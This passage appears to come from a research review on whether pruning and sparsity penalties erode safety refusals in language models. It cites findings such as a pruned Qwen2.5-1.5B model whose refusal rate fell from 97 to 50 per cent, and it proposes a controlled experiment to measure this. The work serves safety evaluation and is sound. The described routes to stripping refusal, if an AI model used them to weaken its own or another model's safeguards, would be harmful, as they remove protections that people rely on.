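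In the parity experiment, a group lasso erased the unused skill. Refusal would probably not disappear completely, because it shares many weights with general ability. A pruned model might still understand a harmful request but decline it less reliably.

Existing results from pruning without a penalty are consistent with this prediction. Calibrating Wanda on refusals preserved refusal under attack better than calibrating it on ordinary instructions. Dhoka and colleagues removed a quarter of Qwen2.5-1.5B's layers, then gave the model recovery training without safety examples. Its refusal rate was then 50 per cent, compared with 97 per cent before pruning. Many experiments calibrate on text with few or no refusals. Even *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (2026), which tests pruned models for fairness, privacy, robustness and ethics, uses Wikipedia text for calibration.

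None of the studies discussed so far measured refusal before and after a sparsity penalty. The capability tests for DReSS and TRSP cover only perplexity and accuracy, so they do not show whether refusal would survive the same treatment in a chat model.

A test would need the control described earlier, a model given equal training without the penalty, because further training alone can weaken refusal. This happened when Wei and colleagues fine-tuned on 50 ordinary instructions. The test should also compare training on ordinary text with training on the same text plus examples of refusals and of helpful answers to harmless requests. After deleting the penalised weights, the experimenters would count refusals, useful harmful answers and gibberish separately, and check how often the model declined harmless requests.
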